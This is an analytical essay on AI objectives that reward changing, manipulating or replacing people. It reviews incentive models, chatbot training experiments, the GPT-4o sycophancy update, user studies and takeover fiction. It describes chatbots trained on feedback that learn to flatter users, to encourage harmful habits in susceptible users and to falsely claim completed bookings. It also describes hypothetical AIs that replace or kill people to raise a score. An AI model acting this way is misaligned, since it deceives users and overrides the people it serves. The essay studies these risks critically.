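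In a thought experiment based on the cooking video game *Overcooked*, an AI changes what a person wants just by getting in the way. A human player and a robot make soup together, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. The player cares about the game's score but also enjoys some tasks more than others. A player who enjoys only delivering plates gets one point of enjoyment per soup, while one who enjoys only delivering onions gets up to three. Players also come to like what they do, so each onion they deliver moves their taste halfway from where it is to enjoying only onions. If the player starts out enjoying only plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward can gain by blocking the plates until the player gives up and turns to onions. The robot doesn't lie, and the player ends up having more fun, but the robot has changed the player's preferences to favour a task the game offers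 more of.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one example, an AI can at each step either expose a person named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The outside world stays the same throughout.

Natural Bob scores an act of influence at −100, but once influenced, he scores each further act at +100. Natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10, while influenced Bob scores it at −100. The scores for doing nothing are based on the figures Carroll and colleagues give for a second example with the same mathematics.

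Suppose the AI influences Bob at every step. The first act happens while he is still natural Bob and scores −100. Each of the other H − 1 acts scores 100, so the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. An AI that never influences him scores 10H.

| Number of steps (H) | Influence at every step | Never influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

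Influence scores higher than doing nothing when 100H − 200 exceeds 10H, which requires H to be greater than about 2.2, so at least three steps. This result does not depend on doing nothing scoring 10 per step. If it scored 0, the two policies would tie at two steps and influence would still score higher at three.

The AI counts Bob's objection at full weight, but only once, because no natural Bob remains to object after the first step. If natural Bob had scored all ten steps, constant influence would have earned −1,000 instead of 800.

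A defender of real-time reward can reply that if the numbers are right, the AI is right to convert Bob, since his later approval outweighs his earlier dislike. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes a person's good can be added up over time and that one self's points are worth the same as another's. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. A defender can also reply that natural Bob should give conversion a far lower score if it would really be so bad. To make the AI indifferent, he would have to score the first act at 100 − 90H, which is −800 for ten steps and −89,900 for a thousand. But if natural Bob may adjust his score to get his way, influenced Bob may do the same, and each would keep changing his score to outweigh the other's, without end.

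These answers cast doubt on the sum as a measure of what is good for Bob, but they don't prove that he is worse off as a conspiracy theorist. Someone who accepts the sum can still think he is better off. Whoever is right, an AI that maximises U_RT has an incentive to convert him and will do so.

### The same numbers for manipulation and for help

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best for both, so Carroll and colleagues call the case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have.

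Most people would side with natural Bob. The second example has the same numbers and transitions but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100. A nudge makes her energised, and energised Diana scores nudges at +100 and wants them even when she is tired. Here many people would side with energised Diana, although tired Diana may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

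If natural Bob and energised Diana are both the right judges, no general formula that uses only these numbers can get both cases right, because its input is the same in each. The same problem arises with the drug in the water. An antidepressant might raise a depressed person's rating of an unchanged life from 0.3 to 0.7, and the tranquilliser in the story raises contented people's ratings from 0.80 to 0.97. An AI could not tell from the ratings alone which drug was treating an illness.

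One objection is that the model leaves out important differences between the two stories. Diana may have hired the trainer, and the theories shown to Bob may be false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the model omits, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant and get people to score it correctly. They also admit that their reward functions cannot directly express a preference about preferences, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. I would add to the objection that a person judging the two cases would first look at how the change came about and whether Diana had agreed to it, neither of which is in the scores.

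Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one true reward function, beneath the changing ones, that an AI could serve instead. They also doubt that anyone could recover it if it existed. Existing methods for learning what people want also treat their mistakes and moods as preferences. Such a method might infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose.

It is not obvious what counts as a changed preference. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, and it would be odd to say their values had changed. But a meal and an appetite suppressant both end hunger, so an AI that checks only whether a person still wants something cannot tell whether it has satisfied the desire or removed it.

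*Constructive Alignment* (2026) tries to avoid deciding which preference changes are good by limiting their size. It treats preference change as natural, and its concern is large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the AI, especially those that leave the person worse off. Its proposed rule compares a person's preferences with how they would have developed under a reference policy, then caps both the total difference and the change at any one step. The rule would probably keep the drug out of the water. It might also block a therapy that worked quickly, unless the designers could say which patients it left better off, which would require them to decide which changes are good.

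### What the incentive needs

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence when every optimal policy for it makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. This definition is broad enough to include influence that is only a side effect, so it can apply to an AI that doesn't plan to change anyone. It also depends on "doing nothing" having a clear meaning, which can be hard to specify for a real system.

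The AI must first be able to change people, because no objective can reward influence if every available policy leaves their cognitive states to develop as they would have anyway. This ability depends partly on how far ahead the AI looks in training. An AI that looks only five steps ahead cannot discover a form of influence that takes ten steps.

The change must also increase the AI's total reward. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which nothing happens by chance and one particular action moves the person permanently from one cognitive state to another. They prove that if the AI can get a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon includes the change. This is because the reward lost in making the change is limited, while the extra reward afterward keeps accumulating.

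For example, suppose that drugging the water in the story causes an outcry that holds the survey's average rating at 0.50 instead of 0.80 for a year, and that the rating then settles at 0.97. The outcry lowers the total rating by 12 × 0.30 = 3.6 points, and each later month adds 0.17, so the AI is ahead after 22 more months. It would leave the water alone if its horizon were two years, but drug it if its horizon were ten.

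An AI that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to make changes that end in contentment and to avoid those that end in lasting dissatisfaction, even when the person badly wants them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but as an unhappy poet he would score every step at −10, so the AI leaves him as he is. It would also talk him out of the ambition if that raised his later scores.

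Finally, the changed person's judgements have to count. If only natural Bob's scores mattered, the AI would have no reason to convert him, though freezing people's initial values brings other problems. A designer might instead let people judge everything in retrospect. Manipulation is then optimal even if the AI plans only one step ahead, because a single act of influence gets a score of 100 from the Bob it produces, while doing nothing gets 10. Retrospective judgement is common, since the people who help to train language models usually rate a response after reading it.

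A shorter horizon is therefore not a reliable fix, and it can even make things worse. An AI that looks only one step ahead uses misleading headlines because they win clicks now, whereas a longer horizon might lead it to avoid them because they lose users' trust later. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon could also let a system discover how to make its users addicted.

Designers can instead try to keep the AI from taking its influence into account. The Alignment Forum discussion *counterfactual control incentives* describes a system that chooses which posts to show. If a user clicks on a post about pandas, their opinion of pandas changes, and they will then click on every later panda post. Showing pandas therefore gets the most clicks. An agent that ignores this effect when planning shows cats instead. Its posts can still change the user's opinions, but it doesn't choose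 them for that purpose.

Even when all the conditions hold, a trained system may not find the policy that its objective favours. In the abstract of a workshop version of their paper, Carroll and colleagues claim that agents trained with current techniques "will systematically attempt" to shift people's preferences. In the conference version, they argue more cautiously that these techniques may reward such influence. The cautious wording fits the argument better, because small invented cases can prove that an incentive is possible but can't show how often real systems act on it.

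### Losing control to an AI that does what people intend

Some researchers conclude more broadly that an AI should be judged on how it shapes people's values as well as on how well it satisfies them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces the incentive argument from 2022 work on recommender systems to a 2026 paper by Kanwal and Tran, who see alignment as the problem of "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences".

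Researchers often define a safe AI as one that does what humans intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that such systems will tend to take away human agency, meaning people's power to control their present and future social, political and economic goals. They say this would happen by design.

Human intentions are shaped by biology, society and, increasingly, AI, but the usual picture of alignment treats them as coming from outside the system, with the AI's job being to match them. An AI that tries to fulfil people's intentions can therefore also change them, and Mitelut and colleagues argue that reducing people's agency eventually becomes the simplest way to meet its objectives. This can happen even if the AI does not seek power or mean to weaken anyone. As it helps people choose, it removes options from consideration until their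 choices converge on one.

People might not notice that they were being changed. Mitelut and colleagues review research in psychology and neuroscience on the feeling of being in control, and conclude that outside influences can manipulate this feeling and that it can persist when people are not the cause of what happens. They argue that humans have not evolved any mechanism that protects them from losing control in this way.

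They also ran simulations in which a truthful, non-coercive AI recommends actions to people. The AI learns by adjusting its estimate of each action's value whenever the reward differs from the prediction. Even under these conditions, biases that arose by chance could grow. When the AI could affect people's values, it changed their goals drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences on them.

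Simple arithmetic helps explain that last result. Random pushes in both directions mostly cancel out, so *n* pushes of size 1 typically move a person a distance of about √n. Steady pushes of size 0.01 move the person 0.01 × n, which catches up after 10,000 pushes. Steady pushes of size 0.1 catch up after only 100. An AI that people consult many times a day could therefore change them more than its effect on any one decision suggests, provided it keeps pushing in the same direction.

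The simulations are simple, however, and show only that agency can shrink. The claim that intent-aligned systems converge on this outcome also depends on what "intent-aligned" means. An AI that carries out one instruction and then stops gains nothing from changing what its user will want tomorrow. The claim is more convincing for an AI that works for years to keep people's wishes fulfilled, because such an AI meets the conditions for an influence incentive.

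Mitelut and colleagues regard agency as necessary for well-being, and they want AI systems to protect it as a separate goal, even at some economic cost. But they allow that an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer, and better for their well-being, than one that pursued the goals people had chosen.

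## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots

The suspicion that AI systems are already making people easier to please combines four claims: that a system can gain by influencing people, that training teaches it to do so, that users like the result, and that the influence changes them permanently or for a long time. The incentive to influence people follows from arithmetic like that in Bob's case, and simulations support this. Training has taught systems to act on that incentive in laboratories, and probably in one product with hundreds of millions of users. Many users, though not all, prefer a chatbot that flatters them. The evidence for lasting change is thin and conflicting.

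### Simulated users

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, raised these questions before chatbots did. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and other colleagues trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. The researchers then scored each recommender by the tastes its users had at the time, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. One set of runs gave these scores:

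| Tastes used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Recommender with a penalty for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender scores higher on users' current tastes, which clicks reflect, but its recommendations are worth nothing by users' original tastes. The penalty lowers the score on current tastes by about 30% and raises the other two scores by far more. But the researchers wrote the rules by which tastes shift, so the result shows what training does when users are malleable, not how malleable real people are.

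*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test on a chatbot. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot to produce more of what these simulated users liked.

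Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and to agree with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed. It learned either to claim that it had made the booking or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The remark about the weather is a small example of alteration, because the chatbot tried to weaken a wish it could not satisfy.

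In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy conversations, the researchers also tried making only 2% of users susceptible. They had a language model write background details hinting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging the susceptible users in harmful habits and giving everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original.

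Singling out susceptible users resembles replacing people more than altering them, because a chatbot that can find users who are already easy to please doesn't have to change anyone. But the other 98% of users still counted toward the chatbot's score, whereas an AI that chose its own population could exclude them. A commercial chatbot is somewhat closer to that case, because people who dislike it can leave, and a company that trains on user feedback then learns only from those who stay.

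Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and argue only that some minority of people plausibly respond this way. They also tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give its makers false confidence. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation.

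### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 27 April, the company rewrote the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

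OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Training rewards a model's responses according to several signals, such as whether they are correct and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's written rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so this is a clear case of a measure leading a model away from what its designers said they wanted. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted.

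User approval misled OpenAI a second time when the company was deciding whether to release the update. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI ran no tests specifically for sycophancy before release, and it gave more weight to the users. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* highlights the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

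This is the best evidence from a real product that training can exploit people's liking for agreement. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and did not report the effect of each change. The flattery may also have come from the model's standing instructions rather than its training. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted those instructions and found differences from the later version that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions to curb the flattery, so the differences could be part of the fix rather than evidence of the cause. The episode also doesn't show that the update changed anyone. It was in full use for only a few days, and OpenAI was able to withdraw it.

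Sycophancy was not limited to that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models from several companies. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the posters in 51% of cases, which is less striking than it looks, because a coin toss would have done so half the time. Ordinary requests for advice are a fairer test. Among replies that clearly took a side, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so considerably more often. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

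### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the other, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their own lives. Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, those who talked with the flattering chatbot also trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

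In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants each had short conversations with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, none of them labelled. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

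The remaining 45.4% chose one of the others. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions in which many people found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, and about 1.4% of the discussion raised concerns about addiction. People who discuss flattery online have noticed it, so they are probably less taken in than most. Still, their irritation suggests that a chatbot maximising approval would flatter selectively, much as the one trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do.

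### What flattery does to people's judgement

In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, people who had talked with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants only imagined the dispute. In an exploratory analysis of the messages they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% without it. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but being told this did not significantly reduce the reply's effect on their judgement.

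These figures depend heavily on what the researchers compared flattery with. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, they instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the two groups could therefore come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and report that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Their title also mentions dependence, but they measured people's stated intention to come back.

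Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation, participants who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no less willing to see that person's side. The two studies don't contradict each other, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right. But the null result makes it more likely that the critical chatbot produced part of the gap in the earlier experiments.

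Their main study lasted three weeks and began with 1,400 people, chosen to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Some had 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. The researchers picked topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend, because uncritical approval is most likely to matter in those cases.

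Participants still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the flattering chatbot reduced this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-life social contact was also slightly lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Both differences are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary). The flattering chatbot had no significant effect on how much time participants spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, their willingness to admit they might be mistaken, or how highly they rated themselves against the average person. Emotional well-being did not differ between the chatbots.

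The drop in social satisfaction only partly fits the scenario in which an AI makes people easy to please. Participants felt that the flattering chatbot understood them almost as well as the people in their lives did. According to the researchers' statistical analysis, this narrower gap between how well the chatbot and other people seemed to understand them accounted for much of the drop. If so, the flattery made people slightly *harder* for one another to satisfy. An AI would have some reason to avoid this effect if its objective were people's satisfaction with life as a whole, but none if its objective were only their satisfaction with the AI.

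### Signs of lost autonomy in real conversations

Experiments can isolate causes, but they don't measure how often something happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read and classify the conversations.

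They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts in ways that do not fit their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly looked for the *potential* for disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or a user handing over every moral judgement. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

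In most of these conversations, users asked for what the chatbot gave them. They asked whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them, or exactly what to write in a text message, and then accepted the answer. This differs from the usual picture of manipulation, in which the machine starts with a plan and the person resists.

Signs that harm had occurred were even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not fit their own values. Some had sent a message the chatbot drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

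The researchers found no clear case in this sample of a user making value judgements that were not their own, the category closest to an AI changing what someone cares about. But they could detect such a case only if the user noticed the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted would have no reason to complain, so the absence of cases is little evidence that such shifts don't happen.

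Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which resembles the case of Bob, who approves of the influence once it has worked. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received less approval than average, probably because many of these users expressed regret. The data cannot show how the same users would have rated a reply that left more of the thinking to them.

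High approval doesn't necessarily carry over into training. Companies commonly train a *preference model* to predict which responses people will prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. The researchers tested one by writing 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generating up to 32 replies to each, and picking the reply the model scored highest. The share of disempowering picks changed little as the number of replies increased. The preference model therefore did not strongly favour such replies, but it did not discourage them either. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grading was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect.

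Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. But the rise continued over several months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of it, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have begun to rate conversations. Fewer people may also have left ratings about mistakes as the models made fewer plain ones, which would make troubled personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

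### Do the changes last?

Few studies can show that a chatbot has changed someone lastingly. To do so, researchers need to measure the person's choices or values well after the conversations end and compare them with those of similar people who did not have those conversations.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, followed people's preferences for a month. Working with OpenAI, they asked participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned each person at random to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. At the start and the end, 981 participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues:

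| Topics | Would choose an AI, start | Would choose an AI, end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Among participants who discussed personal topics, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (Participants could choose both.) The share hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics, who also used ChatGPT every day, so familiarity with the product cannot explain the shift.

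The trial has weaknesses. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the final analysis, and many of the others were excluded because they missed daily tasks or surveys. The groups already differed by up to 11 percentage points at the start, although the researchers adjusted for this. They also measured stated preferences rather than behavior, and did so as soon as the month ended.

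Even if the shift is real, people's preferences may have changed because they learned something. In shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Those who talked with the AI found it much more supportive than they had expected, and 70.1% of them said afterwards that they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a stranger. Someone who tries a new restaurant and decides to go back has changed preferences in much the same way, and few people would call that a loss of autonomy.

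Fang and other colleagues had earlier looked at different outcomes from the month-long trial. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the conditions they assigned people to had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to their users, people felt closer to the chatbot and considered it more useful with each session. The increases were similar in every group, which suggests that repeated use mattered more than the design.

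Two other studies measured values more directly, and their results differ on how long the effects last. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes moved people's stated priorities towards personal concerns. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points (roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations) larger than in a group that had no back-and-forth with the AI. It had weakened by the next task. The conversation also gave people more time to reflect, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that extra time from the AI's influence.

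A temporary shift in someone's views can still matter if they are making a decision at the time. It is also a problem for any AI that learns what people value by talking with them, because the conversation may change their answers. If the AI treats those answers as settled, the temporary shift becomes part of its objective.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), by contrast, reports effects that persisted. It compares a control group with people whom a chatbot had tried to make morally stricter or more lenient. Both groups rated, at three points in time, how immoral certain acts were and how much punishment they deserved. The paper suggests that chatbots can tailor their arguments unusually well, which may keep the effect from fading, and that people may not notice the influence. The two studies may disagree because their chats had different purposes.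 A chatbot that argues for a moral view gives the person reasons to remember, whereas a chat that only brings personal concerns to mind may have no influence once the person turns to something else.

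## Replacing people with others who are easier to satisfy

Changing a person takes effort, and the change may wear off. If an AI's measure of satisfaction counts whoever exists at the time of measurement, the AI can avoid both problems by influencing who exists. It can encourage some births and prevent others, design people from conception, or get rid of those who score badly.

Hibbard's average covers only the people alive when the AI starts to act because, as he explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, counting future people would motivate the AI to create new humans "whose utility functions are more easily maximized". One drawback of a fixed list is that it leaves out everyone born later.

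### An invented example

To use made-up numbers, suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources, each a bundle of land, energy, food and care. An ordinary person needs 100 units and scores 0.8 on satisfaction. A simplified person, designed to want only a small room and plain food, needs 1 unit and scores 1.0.

| Population | Number of people | Total score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
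| Simplified | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The simplified population scores higher on both the total and the average, but for different reasons. Its total is higher mainly because its members need few resources. Each unit of resources used on them produces 1 point, compared with 0.008 for ordinary people. They would not even have to be content. If each of them scored only 0.01, a thousand of them would still total 10, more than the ordinary population's 8. The average does not depend on resources or population size, so one simplified person gives the same average as a thousand. But simplified people have to score above 0.8 to raise the average, so an AI that maximised it would not create people who scored 0.01.

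The choice of measure also affects what happens to the ten ordinary people. Under the total, each of them uses resources that could support a hundred simplified people, so keeping one alive lowers the AI's score by 99.2 points. Under the average, an AI with spare resources can outnumber them instead. If it adds 990 simplified people, the average rises to 0.998, and the AI has only a slight reason to remove the original ten, whom it could also leave to die of old age.

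If the AI maximises total satisfaction, having more resources does not protect the ordinary people. With a million units, it could support a million simplified people. Keeping the ten ordinary people would use 1,000 of those units and lower the total to 999,008, a loss of less than 0.1%. Most human administrators would readily accept that loss, but a strict maximiser would not unless its objective gave it some other reason to keep them.

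The weakest assumption here is the amount of resources needed to make a person content. Nobody knows how small it could be, and the 100-to-1 ratio is a guess. If the AI maximizes the total score, any advantage in score per unit of resources is enough to favor replacement in the long run. But if the advantage were small, the resources needed to design and raise new people, and to overcome everyone's resistance, might outweigh it for a long time.

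### Removing people who score badly

An AI that cannot design people may still be able to raise average satisfaction by removing the least satisfied. Suppose three people score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.7. If the third person dies and the measure excludes the dead, the average rises to 0.9. Raising the third person's score to 0.9 by curing the cause of their misery would give the same average, so the AI would pick whichever was easier. A school can similarly raise its average exam score by persuading its weakest pupils not to sit the exam.

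The AI has an incentive to remove anyone who scores below the average. If three people score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, removing the lowest scorer raises the average from 0.8 to 0.85, and removing the next raises it to 0.9. If nothing else counted, the AI would keep only the highest scorer.

To avoid this danger, Hibbard gives the dead a score of 0, so killing the third person in the first example would lower the average to 0.6. He also considers judging a future by its least satisfied member, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. This can endanger miserable people, even though it seems to protect them. If the dead aren't counted, killing the third person raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, three times the gain under the average. If the dead count as 0, the score stays at 0 after the first death, whatever the AI does for the living. Partly for this reason, Hibbard prefers an average that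 gives extra weight to improvements for people with low scores.

The killing by itself lowers the total from 2.1 to 1.8. But if the victim's 100 units of resources can then support a hundred simplified people, the total rises to 101.8. An AI maximizing the total therefore has a reason to spare a low scorer only as long as it has no better use for that person's resources.

### What the word "human" would protect

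An objective that counts only humans excludes some bad outcomes, such as molecular pictures of smiles or the tiny reward-receiving programs in Yudkowsky's imagined exchange between an AI and its teacher. But it does not specify which humans, so people who do not exist yet qualify as well as people who do. It also leaves open how similar to an ordinary person a being must be to count as human.

For each kind of being x, let s(x) be its score and c(x) its cost. Let H(x) be 1 if the AI's test counts it as human and 0 if not. An AI with B units that maximises the total, and fills the world with one kind of being, gets

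total = B × s(x) / c(x), choosing only among beings with H(x) = 1

The AI therefore looks for whatever passes the test and has the highest score per unit of resources. Any feature that uses resources without raising the score or helping to pass the test is waste. Depending on the test, that could include curiosity, a long memory, a talent for mathematics or a full-sized body.

A genetic test for who counts as human might accept a body with a human genome and just enough brain to be content. A recogniser trained on pictures and conversations might accept anything that looks and talks like a person. A legal definition such as "born to human parents" might accept children whom the AI had redesigned before birth. Designers can make the test stricter, so that even the most easily satisfied being that passes is more like an ordinary person, but a strict test may also exclude real people, such as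 those with rare genetic conditions. To rule out every diminished version of a human, the designers would have to spell out what matters about being human. That is about as hard as defining well-being, the problem that led them to use a measure.

An AI could also replace people with easily satisfied creatures even if nobody told it to make people happy. Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed fictional scenario about an AI race. In one ending, which Marcus calls "downright terrifying" in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, laboratories and data centres that suit an AI called Agent-4 cover the Earth's surface in 2035. Bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at reports of the AI's work and "excitedly approving of everything".

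Agent-4 has almost no concern for what humans want. Its developers trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and it keeps the creatures because they satisfy some of its drives. According to *AI 2027*, such drives might form when a model in training learns to impress and flatter people because doing so is useful, and later pursues this for its own sake. That would explain the creatures, since beings bred to be impressed approve more reliably than people do.

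The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells several versions of a story about Mink, a chatbot trained to maximise users' engagement. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells them, a superintelligent Mink in the first version cages humans and makes them chat all day and express constant delight. In the second, it prefers artificial partners, so it kills everyone and builds partners that are always delighted. In the third, strange strings of text trigger its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation does, so its artificial partners send it those instead.

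Yudkowsky and Soares present the first version as a toy example that is far too simple to happen. In their most complicated version, Mink ends up preferring angry partners, for no reason that anyone could have foreseen. They use these examples to argue that training produces goals nobody can predict. If they are right, nobody can confidently forecast that an AI would replace humanity with easily satisfied humans. An AI trained to please people might not end up maximising anyone's satisfaction, so contented replacements would be only one of many possible outcomes.

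The replacements might also feel nothing. If the AI identifies humans by appearance and satisfaction by behaviour, a convincing puppet would pass as a satisfied human. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page in the book's online supplement, includes a parable by Soares in which an AI fills galaxies with "vaguely human-shaped mockeries". They perform endless, complicated dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training, and neither they nor the AI has any experiences.

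### Taking the word out

Removing the word "human" removes the condition H(x) = 1. The AI can then choose animals, programs and things nobody has a name for, as well as everything it could choose before, so the best available score per unit is at least as high as it was. Suppose that in the invented example a circuit that only feels pleasure uses 0.001 units and scores 1.0. The AI's 1,000 units would then produce a total score of 1,000,000 instead of 1,000.

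An AI that maximises pleasure could end up producing hedonium. In Bostrom's description, quoted in Stafforini's *Hedonium*, the AI runs digital minds in a state of euphoria and leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. It takes any computational shortcut that its definition of pleasure permits, and might drop faculties such as memory and keep only the reward circuitry. According to the EA Forum, Carl Shulman introduced the term *hedonium* in a 2012 essay, and a related term, *utilitronium*, can cover other things that a utilitarian might want to maximise, such as satisfied preferences. An AI that counted fulfilled desires could similarly mass-produce minds with a single desire that was already met.

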